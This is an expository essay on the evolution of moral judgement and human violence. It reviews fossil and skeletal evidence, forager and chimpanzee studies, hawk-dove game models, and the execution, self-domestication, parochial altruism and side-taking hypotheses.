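The theory has biological support, since similar hormones regulate parental care and adult bonds. But it depends heavily on its definitions, under which a motive to help is a minimal form of obligation and a negative reaction to a partner's behaviour is a minimal norm. On this view, a great many species have morality. Someone who thinks that obligation involves judging an act wrong will see parental care as one of the older ingredients of morality, and Prinz could agree. Van Schaik and colleagues present their account as an alternative to Ayala's because they hold that moral feelings began in social relationships and not in general reflection. But moral judgements could still be a by-product even if the feelings had a social origin.

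### What would tell the accounts apart

To show that moral judgement is a product of natural selection, an adaptationist has to show that it was heritable, that individuals differed in it, and that those who had it left more descendants as a result, as Pölzler (2017) explains in *Are moral judgements adaptations?* Judgements do not fossilise, so researchers rely on signs such as universality, early development and apparent fit to some ancestral problem. By-products and inventions can show the same signs. Reading, for example, is an invention, yet it has a uniform place in the brain. Telling these accounts apart would take more specific observations, and each account suggests some.

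| Account | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Joyce: conscience evolved to secure cooperation | People in societies with little Western influence regard some duties as binding whatever anyone wants or decrees, and this keeps them cooperating when sympathy and foresight fail |
| Tomasello: obligation evolved from interdependence | Across cultures, children feel bound to partners in joint work before they feel bound by group norms, whatever their parents teach |
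| Dwyer, Mikhail and Hauser: moral grammar | Children draw a moral distinction that their experience could not have taught them, and moral systems vary only within a short list of patterns |
| Prinz: by-product of emotion and learning | Differences in emotional discipline predict which acts children moralise, and no injury impairs moral judgement alone |
| Ayala: by-product of intelligence | Moral judgement develops in step with foresight and abstract reasoning, even in people with little guilt or sympathy |
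| Sripada and Stich: innate equipment for learning norms | Children learn new norms from much less evidence than they need for other facts of equal complexity |
| Heyes: culturally inherited skill | Children who hear less talk about rules and reasons are slower to understand norms of every kind, though they learn as well as others from reward and punishment |
| Machery: historical invention | Some societies enforce many norms but treat none of them as a separate, moral class |

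The most direct experiment would be to raise children without moral guidance, which would be unethical. Heyes instead recommends observing children at home and recording what they see and hear about right and wrong before they first show a moral ability. Laboratory studies and computer models can show that a child could have learned something, but not whether children do learn it that way.

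## How violent was the human evolutionary past?

Anyone who claims that violence or moral judgement is an adaptation has to show that it evolved because it helped people leave more descendants. If humans evolved a tendency to attack others, attackers must at some time have left more descendants than people who held back. People who held back must sometimes have left more if humans also evolved a restraint on violence, such as a fear of provoking revenge. In either case, violence must have affected who had children. It could have done so without being a common cause of death, since predators can shape the evolution of a species they seldom catch.

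Most of the debate is about war. The anthropologist Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, defines war broadly, as attacks in which a coalition from one group tries to kill members of another. A raid with a single victim counts, and so do some attacks by chimpanzees, wolves and ants. Supporters of the "deep roots" view think war in this sense is at least as old as our species, and some trace it to the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Others think war is a recent invention that came mainly with settled life and farming. Many of them accept that individuals killed each other long before that, so finding an ancient murder victim would not settle the question.

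### An estimate from other mammals

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, estimated how violent humans would be expected to be, given how violent related species are. They collected records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share of each species' deaths caused by its own members. Almost 40 percent of the species had at least some such deaths, and the average share across all the species was 0.3 percent. These killings were uncommon among bats and whales but frequent among primates. They were also more frequent in group-living species and in territorial ones.

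The researchers then tested whether closely related species have similar levels of killing. They used a statistic called lambda, which is 0 if close relatives are no more alike than distant ones, and 1 if they are as alike as they would be had the trait drifted at random while species branched off from one another. Lambda was about 0.6, so how often members of a species kill each other can be partly predicted from its relatives.

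"The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence" predicts how often humans would kill each other from our position on the mammal family tree, leaving out data on killing in our own species. It repeats the calculation with and without data on Neanderthals, and with and without adjusting for humans being social and territorial. On average, the calculations predicted that other humans would cause 2 percent of human deaths, nearly seven times the mammal average. The same method gave 2.3 percent for early primates and 1.8 percent for the ancestor of the apes.

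Finally, they compared the prediction with records from over 600 human populations, including skeletons, anthropologists' reports and official statistics, dating from about 50,000 years ago to the present. The level of violence in prehistoric populations did not differ from the prediction. Most later periods were more violent, until violence fell markedly in the modern age, which the researchers date from about 500 years ago.

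The type of society mattered too. Prehistoric bands and tribes were close to 2 percent, but recent bands and tribes were above it, as were chiefdoms (ranked societies usually based on kinship). States were below it. Recent bands and tribes may only look more violent than prehistoric ones because anthropologists can ask living people how their relatives died. Or they may actually be more violent, because they live closer together or because of contact with colonial societies.

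For humans, the 2 percent figure covers deaths from murder, infanticide and execution as well as war. For other mammals, it also includes deaths of young abandoned by their mothers and deaths from accidental injury, neither of which is violence in the sense of intentional harm. Gómez and colleagues combined these causes because few species have good enough records to separate them.

### What the estimate can say about genes

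Gómez and colleagues conclude that humans "have phylogenetically inherited their propensity for violence." Related species could have similar levels of killing because they share genes, but also because they tend to live in similar groups and compete over similar things, so the conclusion does not mean that genes cause 2 percent of deaths. Gómez and colleagues partly accept this, since they think that group living and territoriality contribute to what humans inherited. Their method also cannot show whether killing was an adaptation or a by-product of something else, such as competition for mates.

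Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives, so the method would predict similar levels of killing from their positions on the evolutionary tree, yet chimpanzees kill one another far more often. A species can therefore differ greatly from what its relatives would suggest, and the match between the prediction for humans and the prehistoric record could be partly luck. The differences between human societies are also hard to explain genetically. Violence rose and fell within a few thousand years, and within a few centuries during the last 500 years, which is too fast for genetic change to be the main cause.

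Still, a violent death rate of 2 percent would be enough for natural selection to act on. Suppose that an inherited trait halves the risk of being killed, from 2 percent to 1 percent, and that all victims die before having children. People with the trait would then leave about 1 percent more descendants in each generation. In the simplest model of selection, the trait would spread from 1 person in 100 to 99 in 100 in about 900 generations, or roughly 23,000 years. It would take longer if many victims already had children, and the trait might not spread at all if it also made people worse at finding food or mates. The trait could be strength, caution, skill at making allies or a readiness to strike first, since any of these could reduce the risk of being killed.

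### Wounds in ancient bones

Skeletons are more direct evidence, though they are often harder to interpret than they look. The best-known early site is Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in the Nile Valley in what is now Sudan. It is at least 13,400 years old, older than farming in the area. Excavators in the 1960s found stone points and flakes in and around the skeletons, and many later writers cited the site as the earliest evidence of organised war.

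*New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene* (Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues, 2021) reports that a re-examination of the remains of 61 people from the cemetery found 106 previously unrecorded injuries. Of the 61, 41 had at least one injury, healed or unhealed, and 25 had marks from projectiles such as arrows or spears. One was a child of about four with projectile wounds to the head and thigh. Another, probably a woman over 30, had been shot from behind, perhaps while running away.

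In their re-analysis, Crevecoeur and colleagues conclude that the people at Jebel Sahaba suffered repeated raids or ambushes rather than a single battle. Several people had healed wounds as well as fresh ones, so they had survived one attack before suffering another. A massacre would normally leave an unusual number of dead between the ages of 10 and 19, because few people that age die of other causes, but Jebel Sahaba has no such excess. Later burials had also disturbed earlier ones, so the dead were not all buried at once. Crevecoeur and colleagues think the attackers were probably other groups competing for land as the climate changed. The evidence for the raids is good, but we cannot tell from the bones what the attackers wanted. Jebel Sahaba may have been more violent than its surroundings. At the nearby cemetery of Wadi Halfa, 22 percent of the skeletons had injuries of this kind, compared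 with 62 percent at Jebel Sahaba.

Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya, looks more like a massacre. It is about 10,000 years old and contains the remains of at least 27 people. The excavators found lethal injuries on ten of the 12 skeletons whose bones were still in place, and some of the dead seemed to have been tied up. *ASU team digs into archaeological argument* (ASU News, 2016) reports that researchers at Arizona State University replied that there may have been no massacre. They argued that the weight of the soil had broken three of the skulls, and that the bodies' positions varied with age, as they might if people had buried them according to custom.

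In *Mirazón Lahr et al. reply*, the excavators reject both arguments. They also point out that most of the remains were scattered, unlike those in a cemetery, and that some bones had projectiles embedded in them. Soil pressure could not have put the projectiles there, so at least some of these people were probably victims of violence, though how many is less certain.

Older cases usually involve one person, and an accident is often possible. *A taphonomic reassessment of Qafzeh 25* (Pantoja-Pérez, Martín-Francés and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut across the jaw of an early *Homo sapiens* man from Qafzeh Cave in Israel, who lived between 92,000 and 145,000 years ago. The bone had begun to heal, so he survived for some time. The researchers suspect an attack because the cut is on the left side of his face, where a right-handed attacker facing him would be most likely to strike (Live Science,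 *100,000 years ago, one of the earliest Homo sapiens outside Africa*). That makes violence somewhat more likely, but a single wound is weak statistical evidence, and the researchers accept that it could have been an accident.

A Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraqi Kurdistan, 70,000 to 75,000 years old, has a round hole in the shoulder blade. Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues (2026) think a wooden spear went in through the front of the chest and probably killed this person quickly (*Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual*). They say it is impossible to know whether this was violence or a hunting accident.

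Other cases are less ambiguous. Sala, Arsuaga and colleagues (2015), in *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene*, report a killing among the ancestors or close relatives of Neanderthals, hundreds of thousands of years ago. Kranioti, Grigorescu and Harvati (2019), in *State of the art forensic techniques reveal evidence of interpersonal violence*, attribute two large fractures in a roughly 33,000-year-old skull from Romania to violence rather than damage after burial. These finds make it very likely that people sometimes killed each other long before farming, but they provide little evidence about whether groups did.

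Larger collections of skeletons give a better idea of how common violence was. The archaeologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli surveyed published skeletons more than 10,000 years old and found few signs of violence apart from those at Jebel Sahaba. They concluded in 2013 that people then lived too far apart to have much reason for war. But a study of 382 skeletons from the Nile Valley by Brukner Havelková and colleagues (2023), which Glowacki discusses, found that violent injuries were more common in the earlier, sparser populations than in the later, denser ones. On the coast of northern Chile, Standen and colleagues (2023) found violence throughout some 10,000 years of fishing and foraging, and lethal injuries became more common in the last few thousand years. Because violence increased over time in one region and decreased in the other, it is risky to generalise from either.

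### What bones cannot show

An arrow can kill someone without damaging the skeleton. Glowacki cites a study of victims of the wars between American federal troops and Native Americans, in which only about one arrow in three had damaged bone. Glowacki infers from this and similar work that archaeologists might miss up to three-quarters of deaths in war. That estimate is probably too high if attackers often hit their victims more than once. If each arrow has a one in three chance of marking bone, someone hit three times has only about a 30 percent chance of having no marks.

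Jebel Sahaba suggests more directly how much violence a count of skeletal wounds can miss. There, 26 percent of the skeletons have unhealed wounds, but the share rises to 54 percent if it includes people found with pieces of stone weapons where their flesh had been. Almost half of these pieces were plain flakes that archaeologists would not have recognised as weapons anywhere else. Gómez and colleagues found no such undercount in periods with both skeletons and official statistics, but those periods are recent, and people by then had different weapons.

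Preservation is an even bigger difficulty. A review of African sites from the past 200,000 years, also cited by Glowacki, found only about a dozen with particularly informative human remains. Most of the others have yielded only teeth or fragments. Hardly any skeletons from this period show signs of death in childbirth or of a buffalo attack, yet nobody concludes that these never happened. For the same reason, the lack of massacres in the early record is only weak evidence that there were none.

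Even a complete skeleton with an arrow in its spine does not show who shot the person. Raids by mobile foragers, hunter-gatherers who move camp often, usually kill one or two people, as does an ordinary murder, so the number of dead does not distinguish the two. In the revenge case, an archaeologist who dug up the murdered brother and the man killed to avenge him could not tell which death was the murder the clan had condemned and which was the revenge it had demanded.

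Other errors make the past look more violent than it was. Healed fractures can come from falls, and some communities may have buried victims of violence separately. Crevecoeur and colleagues consider this second possibility for Jebel Sahaba but think it less likely than a generally high level of violence. Sites with dramatic injuries probably also attract more study and publicity than cemeteries without them.

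### Counting killings among foragers

Because ancient skeletons are scarce, both sides also rely on anthropologists' descriptions of foragers from the past few centuries. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) searched reports on 21 mobile forager societies for individual killings. They found 148 and classified 34 percent as killings between groups. The rest mostly resulted from personal quarrels and other conflicts within groups. Fry and Söderberg concluded that mobile foragers are not particularly warlike.

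By contrast, the economist Samuel Bowles estimated in *Did warfare among ancestral hunter-gatherers affect the evolution of human social behaviors?* (2009) that war caused about 14 percent of deaths on average, based on archaeological sites and records of recent foragers. Bowles made the estimate for a model of parochial altruism, a readiness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility to other groups.

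Fry and Söderberg's figure is a share of killings, while Bowles's is a share of all deaths, but the two are still hard to reconcile. If war accounts for 34 percent of killings and 14 percent of all deaths, then violence of all kinds must account for 41 percent of deaths. Gómez and colleagues estimate only 2 percent for prehistory. On that estimate, if a third to a half of violent deaths are from violence between groups, war causes 1 percent of all deaths or less.

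Estimates differ partly because researchers combine their samples differently. For example, one cemetery might hold 20 people, eight of whom died violently, and another might hold 380 people, none of whom did. The average rate of violent death is 20 percent if each site counts equally, but 2 percent if each skeleton does. Gómez and colleagues weighted their data by the number of individuals and included more populations than earlier researchers had. They think this is probably why they found less prehistoric violence than some of those researchers. Counting skeletons equally gives a better estimate of a typical person's risk, while counting sites equally gives a better idea of how much communities differed.

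The choice of societies matters too. Fry and Söderberg left out settled foragers and people who grow crops, on the grounds that our ancestors were mobile. Glowacki replies that some of their mobile foragers lived within states or beside powerful farmers, which could have kept them peaceful. The Mbuti of central Africa, for example, depend on farmers for much of their food. The Semai of Malaysia, perhaps the most famous peaceful society, fear their stronger neighbours. Some researchers think that ancient foragers often lived along rivers and coasts, where food was plentiful enough for them to settle, and recent foragers who live this way have often had wars. But Glowacki also notes that people who think war has deep roots often count the Yanomamo of the Amazon, who grow crops, as evidence of how our ancestors lived.

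A more serious problem is that Fry and Söderberg recorded no deaths in war when a report described war but gave no number of dead. They therefore recorded none for the Yukaghir of Siberia, although their source describes people watching for raiders at night and taking girls captive. They also recorded none for the Andaman Islanders, whose raiding parties attacked sleeping camps at dawn. Glowacki has written with Richard Wrangham, a leading supporter of deep roots, and is not neutral in this dispute, but these examples come from the reports that Fry and Söderberg used. Another researcher, Raymond Hames, left out unclear cases and put the share of killings that were between groups at 51 percent. The original 34 percent is probably too low.

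Broader surveys suggest that most foragers have had at least occasional war. Carol Ember (1978) found that 90 percent of forager societies had war more often than "rarely or never". Anthropologists may be more likely to write about a war than about years in which nothing happened, so such surveys probably exaggerate how often people fought. The evidence from Australia is harder to dismiss, because the whole continent was inhabited by foragers before colonisation. They raided each other, but also gathered peacefully for trade and ritual. European colonists cannot have caused all the violence in southern Africa. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* (Mole, Sealy and colleagues, 2024) describes three young people killed with a blade there in the early fifteenth century, before the first Europeans arrived.

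### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to humans, but they treat neighbouring groups very differently. Chimpanzees patrol their borders and sometimes kill members of other communities. They can take over a neighbour's territory and even wipe out its community. Glowacki cites evidence that members of successful groups benefit reproductively, which an adaptation would require. A comparison of all the long-term field sites found no link between the killings and humans feeding the animals or cutting down their forests, which some critics had blamed.

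Nobody has reported a killing between bonobo groups, and members of different groups sometimes groom each other and share food. But male bonobos fight each other more often than male chimpanzees do. At one site in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 35 percent of meetings between groups involved physical aggression. At another, large coalitions attacked in nearly half of the 19 observed meetings, often causing injuries. Bonobos may be less lethal than chimpanzees because females form strong alliances, or because their food supply leaves them less to gain from killing rivals.

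The last ancestor humans shared with chimpanzees and bonobos lived six to nine million years ago and may have resembled neither, so we can't settle how violent our ancestors were by picking the ape that fits our view of human nature. Chimpanzees and bonobos have become this different from each other in only about two million years. Chimpanzees also differ among themselves, with much less killing between groups at one well-studied site in west Africa than in the east. They do show that lethal raids can arise without weapons, leaders or property. But they are better evidence about the conditions in which killing benefits the killers than about what our ancestors did.

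### The split at Ngogo

*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) describes how one chimpanzee community split into two hostile groups. It draws on 30 years of observations at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park. With about 200 members, the community was the largest known among wild chimpanzees. Its members had long tended to socialise in a Western and a Central cluster, but they shared a territory and moved and mated between the clusters.

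On 24 June 2015, a party of chimpanzees from the Western cluster fell silent as it approached some from the Central cluster, then ran away while the others chased it. The two clusters began to avoid each other, and by 2018 they were separate groups. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* reports 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group. Between 2018 and 2024, the smaller Western group made 24 attacks, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Another 14 adolescent or adult males from the Central group disappeared without signs of illness, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*, so the death toll may be higher. Researchers have recorded at least two more attacks since 2024.

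Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities split permanently only about once in 500 years. Researchers had seen one earlier case, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where Jane Goodall's team had been giving the animals bananas. Nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo, so feeding cannot explain the split there. Aaron Sandel, the lead author, suspects that the community had grown too large and that its members were competing over food and mates. A change in the male hierarchy coincided with the split, and several adult males who may have linked the two clusters had died the year before. One well-documented case is not enough to show which of these factors mattered most.

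Sandel and colleagues use the split to challenge the idea that human war depends on cultural markers of identity, such as language, religion or ethnicity. Chimpanzees have none of these. The Ngogo chimpanzees had known each other for years, but when their relationships broke down, they divided into two groups and one began killing members of the other. Sandel suggests that cultural differences may also be secondary in human wars, and that friendships across group lines may do more for peace than people realise.

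The first part of this argument is sound, because if chimpanzees can have lethal group conflict without cultural markers, such markers are not necessary for it. But this does not show that the markers are secondary in humans. Chimpanzees fight animals they can recognise individually or meet at a border, whereas people go to war alongside and against strangers, and may use a shared language or religion to know which side they are on. In UT Austin's account, Sandel warns against calling the chimpanzee conflict a civil war, although he uses the phrase himself in Scientific American. The label fits in that former companions are killing each other, but it is misleading if it suggests that chimpanzees are fighting for a cause or for control of a state.

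Brooks, who wrote a commentary on the research for *Science*, points to bonobos as a reason not to treat such conflict as biologically determined. In Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, Brooks notes that bonobos also form stable, distinct groups but live alongside each other without killing.

### What each side still has to explain

Supporters of the view that war has deep roots can explain why it is so widespread among foragers, and why chimpanzees have something like it. They still need evidence that killing between groups, and not just killing, was part of human life before about 15,000 years ago. The poor fossil record could reasonably explain why this evidence is missing, but it does not show how often such killing took place. They also need to explain why groups were so often peaceful with each other. People in southern Africa were exchanging ostrich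 eggshell beads over thousands of kilometres by about 50,000 years ago, which would have been difficult if every stranger was an enemy. Even if war was common, they would have to show that people who fought left more descendants than they would have by trading with other groups or avoiding them.

Those who think war is a recent invention can explain why evidence for it generally increases with settled life, hierarchy and property worth taking. Jebel Sahaba is a problem for the view that war began with farming, but less of a problem for the view that it began with settling down, because Crevecoeur and colleagues think the people there were already partly settled. The wars of mobile foragers in Australia and the Andaman Islands are harder to explain, because few of these foragers had stores or herds to steal. Anyone who sees war as a by-product of abilities put to use in new social conditions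 also has to identify those abilities and explain why people with so little property used them to organise raids.

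## How could selection favour both violence and its condemnation?

Whether fighting helps an animal leave more offspring depends partly on what the animals around it do. Biologists study such cases with game theory, calculating how well a strategy does against the strategies it meets. Their simplest model of fighting shows how some violence can persist in a population without becoming universal, and how a penalty for fighting would reduce it. The model does not explain why anyone would take the trouble to impose the penalty, and the main theories of condemnation disagree about the reason.

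### The hawk and dove game

John Maynard Smith and George Price developed the hawk-dove game, which tries to explain why animals such as red deer occasionally fight over valuable resources, according to *The effects of herding and dispersal behaviour on the evolution of cooperation*. Two individuals meet over a prize worth *V*. A hawk always fights and a dove never does. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that costs *C*. A dove leaves the prize to a hawk, and two doves share it. The average payoffs, counted in expected offspring, are:

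| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| Dove gets | 0 | *V*/2 |

If *p* is the share of hawks, a hawk can expect *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V* and a dove can expect (1 − *p*)*V*/2. Hawks do well when they are rare, because they mostly meet doves. If *C* is larger than *V*, they do badly when they are common, because they keep injuring each other. The population settles where the two do equally well, which is at

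*p* = *V*/*C*

If the prize (*V*) is worth 2 and injury (*C*) takes away 10, the population settles at 20 percent hawks, and everyone can expect 0.8. They would all get 1 if nobody fought, but a single hawk would then get 2, so hawks would spread again. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* notes that *V*/*C* can also be the chance that any one individual fights. The game therefore gives no reason to think that a fifth of the population is violent by nature, since everyone might instead fight a fifth of the time.

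Ito and Yoshimura (2015), in *Social penalty promotes cooperation in a cooperative society*, add a penalty for every hawk, whoever it meets. If bystanders take *k* from each hawk, the stable share becomes

*p* = (*V* − 2*k*)/*C*

A penalty of 0.5 halves the share of hawks to 10 percent, and a penalty of 1 removes them. Since a fight takes two hawks, halving their share cuts fights by three-quarters, from 4 percent of meetings to 1 percent. A penalty of half the prize ends fighting however dangerous fights are, because a hawk that meets a dove gets that much more than a dove would. These figures assume that bystanders catch every hawk. If they catch only one in ten, the punishment has to be ten times as heavy to have the same effect.

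The game also assumes that individuals meet at random and that offspring inherit or copy a fixed strategy. Bystanders penalise a hawk that fights off another hawk as heavily as one that robs a dove, so the game makes no allowance for self-defence. But the most important assumption is that punishers lose nothing by punishing. Ito and Yoshimura treat the society that sets the penalty as independent of the players. This suits their example, Japan's laws against drink-driving, because everyone pays for enforcement through taxes. In a village without police, neighbours have to do the punishing. The offender or his allies may hit back, as *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* points out, and condemning people takes time and effort. Villagers who left the punishing to others would enjoy the same peace without the risk or effort, and would have more children than the punishers.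 Punishment would gradually disappear, and the share of hawks would return to 20 percent.

Condemnation can last, then, only if punishing does the punisher very little harm, benefits the punisher, or helps the punisher's group outcompete other groups. Each of these explanations has supporters.

### Reactive and proactive aggression

The game treats all fighting alike, but many psychologists distinguish two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, such as a punch in an argument. Proactive aggression is a planned attack with a goal, such as a dawn raid on a sleeping camp. The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks human evolution changed the two in opposite directions. *Honor in the Wild* summarises his view as being that self-control made our ancestors slower to lash out and better at planned violence.

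Humans seem unusually even-tempered for an ape, yet they also organise executions and wars. In one comparison that Wrangham worked on, one-on-one fights were between a hundred and a thousand times less frequent among humans than among chimpanzees or bonobos.

The distinction is not always clear. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that the same person can show both kinds of aggression, and that some researchers reject a strict division. A man who waits months to ambush his brother's killer has planned the attack, but he may have been furious the whole time.

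### The execution hypothesis

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has proposed that our ancestors became less aggressive and more moral because they killed the worst bullies among them. Wrangham (2021) develops the idea in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*. In most primates that live in groups, the strongest male, or alpha, dominates the rest by force. At some point, bullied men began to join forces to kill the alpha. If they could kill the most dangerous man in the group, they could kill anyone else, including thieves, cheats and people who supposedly brought bad luck. Hot-tempered men died younger and left fewer children, so over many generations people became less hot-tempered. People who followed the rules and looked after their reputations were safer, and on this view that favoured a sense of fairness, shame and guilt. But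 selection did not work against planned killing by a group, because the killers ran little risk and were rid of a bully.

This would explain why punishing could carry little risk for the punishers. Hunter-gatherer groups often choose an executioner, usually a relative of the condemned man, to kill him by ambush. Choosing a relative presumably makes a feud less likely, and the group's agreement also protects the executioner. Someone who kills without that agreement looks like a danger to everyone and may be killed next. In this account, condemnation and violence therefore support each other, since people can safely kill a man only after they have agreed that he deserves it.

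Boehm believed that chimpanzees also single out bullies. If so, it would be hard to explain why chimpanzees still have domineering alphas. Boehm had collected 13 cases in which gangs severely attacked males of their own group. Wrangham went through them and found little sign of planning. One victim was Pimu, the alpha male of a group at Mahale in Tanzania. He was grooming a rival when he bit the rival's hand for no obvious reason, and the two fought. Nine minutes after the fight began, when the rival had already left, four other males arrived and attacked the wounded Pimu on and off for more than two hours. He died, and Alofu, who had led the attack, became the new alpha.

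Alphas were the attackers in about twice as many of these cases as they were the victims, and the leader of the gang always ended up as alpha. Chimpanzees may replace a bully this way, but they do not get rid of bullying. Wrangham thinks this is because they cannot agree on a target in advance. They don't need to agree when they attack their neighbours, because any stranger can be the target. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and observers saw only the aftermath of some, but the cases still count against Boehm's claim that chimpanzees single out bullies.

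### Evidence for self-domestication

Nobody knows how often people executed each other hundreds of thousands of years ago, so supporters of the hypothesis look for the effects they would expect on bodies and genes. Animals bred for tameness often develop other traits too, such as shorter faces and smaller teeth. A species self-domesticates when it becomes less prone to reactive aggression without another species breeding it for tameness. If this happened to humans, they should show some of the same changes.

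Human fossils do show these traits. From about 300,000 years ago, when the earliest known *Homo sapiens* lived, faces became shorter, molars and brow ridges smaller, bodies lighter, and males and females more alike. Braincases have also shrunk in the past 30,000 years. Neanderthals show no such trend. If selection against hot tempers began that early, it has had about 12,000 generations to act.

The genetic evidence concerns neural crest cells, which move through the embryo and help form the face and the pigment cells of the hair. One theory is that breeding for tameness favours animals in which these cells are fewer or slower to move, which would explain why so many domestic animals have white patches on their feet, tails and foreheads. Researchers have found genetic signs of this in cats, dogs, horses and rabbits. Zanella and colleagues compared modern humans with Neanderthals and Denisovans,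 another extinct human group. They found differences in BAZ1B, a gene that regulates many of the genes that control neural crest cells. Functional tests suggested that these cells form and move more slowly in modern humans, as the self-domestication hypothesis predicts. The link between neural crest cells and tameness is plausible but unproven, as Wrangham accepts.

Direct evidence of how often people fought is less helpful to the hypothesis. Beier and colleagues (2018) found skull injuries in about 5 percent of both Neanderthals and early modern humans. These similar rates do not support the hypothesis, but they do not refute it either, because hunting accidents probably caused some of the injuries and our thinner skulls may break more easily. Some researchers also doubt that domestic animals share a consistent set of traits. Others think that human faces, teeth and skeletons became lighter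 for separate reasons.

Even if humans did domesticate themselves, executions may not have been the cause. Bonobos have shorter faces, smaller teeth and much less aggressive males than chimpanzees, and Wrangham argues that they too domesticated themselves. He attributes this not to executions but to females joining forces against aggressive males and choosing gentler mates. For humans, other researchers have suggested that women preferred less aggressive men, that groups shunned bullies, or that self-control improved as brains grew. Wrangham replies that an alpha male could take food and mates by force unless someone was prepared to kill him. This is a reasonable objection to some of these theories, but female bonobos regularly defeat aggressive males together, so a coalition may be able to restrain males without killing them.

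The hypothesis also has a problem with timing. Planning a secret killing takes language, so language must have been fairly sophisticated before self-domestication began. It must also have been more sophisticated in our ancestors than in Neanderthals, and Wrangham knows of no explanation for this difference. Better weapons are unlikely to have made the difference, because people already had good spears 400,000 years ago and the earliest known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old. No one has yet worked out mathematically when subordinates gain by killing an alpha, who might sometimes be useful to them, for instance by contributing to group efforts.

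### Parochial altruism

The execution hypothesis is about violence within groups, whereas a model Choi and Bowles proposed in 2007 links kindness within groups to violence between them. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) explains that people in the model differ in two ways. Altruists make personal sacrifices to benefit their group, and non-altruists do not. Parochial people avoid peaceful dealings with other groups and provoke conflict with them, while tolerant people get along with other groups. This gives four types: parochial altruists, tolerant altruists, parochial non-altruists and tolerant non-altruists.

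Altruism and parochialism are each a handicap on their own. Altruists do worse than group members who take the benefits and give nothing back. Parochial people miss out on trade and other peaceful exchange, and may start wars that nobody is willing to fight. But a group with many parochial altruists, who are hostile to outsiders and willing to risk their lives for their own side, is likely to win its wars. If the winners take over the losers' land and raise more children, both traits can spread together. The model predicts long peaceful periods, in which tolerant non-altruists are the most common type, and warlike periods, in which parochial altruists are more common.

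This works only if wars are deadly enough and groups are different enough. Suppose one group of 100 people has 60 parochial altruists and another group of 100 has 40. Because of the risks they take, parochial altruists have 10 percent fewer children than their neighbours. Without war, their share of the next generation falls from 50 percent to 47.4 percent. If the first group wins a war that increases its next generation by 20 percent and reduces the other group's by 20 percent, the parochial altruists' share still falls, to 49.4 percent. The war has to shift numbers by about 30 percent before their share rises. But if the groups had started with 80 and 20 parochial altruists, a 20 percent shift would have raised their share to 53.4 percent. In practice, marriage and migration between neighbouring groups keep making them more alike, and most wars probably do not change numbers this much.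 Bowles's estimate of how many ancestral foragers died in war is also far higher than some others.

Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now find the model implausible as an account of genetic evolution, because critics rejected the extra assumptions that account needs. The model could still describe how attitudes change within a lifetime or over a few generations. To test this, they measured altruism by asking people to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by asking them to divide money between a member of their group and an outsider.

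In experimental games with supporters of two rival German football clubs and with American Democrats and Republicans, altruism and parochialism both helped to predict who would pay to harm the rival group. But in the German and American samples, more altruistic people tended to be less parochial. Generosity towards one's own group and hostility towards others therefore do not naturally go together, although some people have both.

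The model also predicts that conflict makes people more altruistic and more parochial. In a study of the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who often fight neighbouring peoples, 54 percent of participants near the border had recently been involved in violence, compared with 16 percent further inland. The people near the border were more generous to other Nyangatom but no more parochial. In a study of 236 Americans, participants favoured their own side slightly more when they saw the conflict between two groups as intense, but they were no more altruistic. Each study therefore supported a different half of the prediction. Neither could assign people to conflict at random, so other differences between the people compared may have affected the results.

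Even if the model is right, it does not explain moral judgement, and it does not deal with violence inside the group at all.

### Condemnation as a way of taking sides

The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban argue that condemning people benefits the condemner. In *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, DeScioli (2016) starts with onlookers to a quarrel in which both people ask for help. If onlookers always back the stronger person, they avoid a dangerous enemy, but the strong soon learn that they can exploit everyone else. If onlookers back their friends and relatives, the sides are often evenly matched, and a small quarrel can become a brawl. Onlookers are safest when they all choose the same side and the same people don't win every time.

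Moral rules can help onlookers take the same side in a dispute. If everyone agrees that stealing is wrong, they can all side against the thief, whoever the thief is. With ten onlookers, a fight of six against six becomes eleven against one, which is likely to end quickly and with little risk to anyone in the majority. In this theory, each punisher risks little because many people punish together, and benefits by avoiding the losing side. *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013) adds that judging people by their actions rather than their identities lets onlookers support different people in different disputes.

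Most earlier theories tried to explain conscience, the ability to judge and restrain one's own behaviour. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of morality*, argue that this approach cannot explain condemnation. A conscience that stops people from harming themselves gives them no reason to want strangers punished for the same act, and they might even benefit from encouraging their rivals to do it. But if other people already condemn an act, a conscience that warns against doing it where they might find out is useful. Joyce's theory explains why a person keeps faith with a partner, while DeScioli and Kurzban's explains why outsiders care whether that person does.

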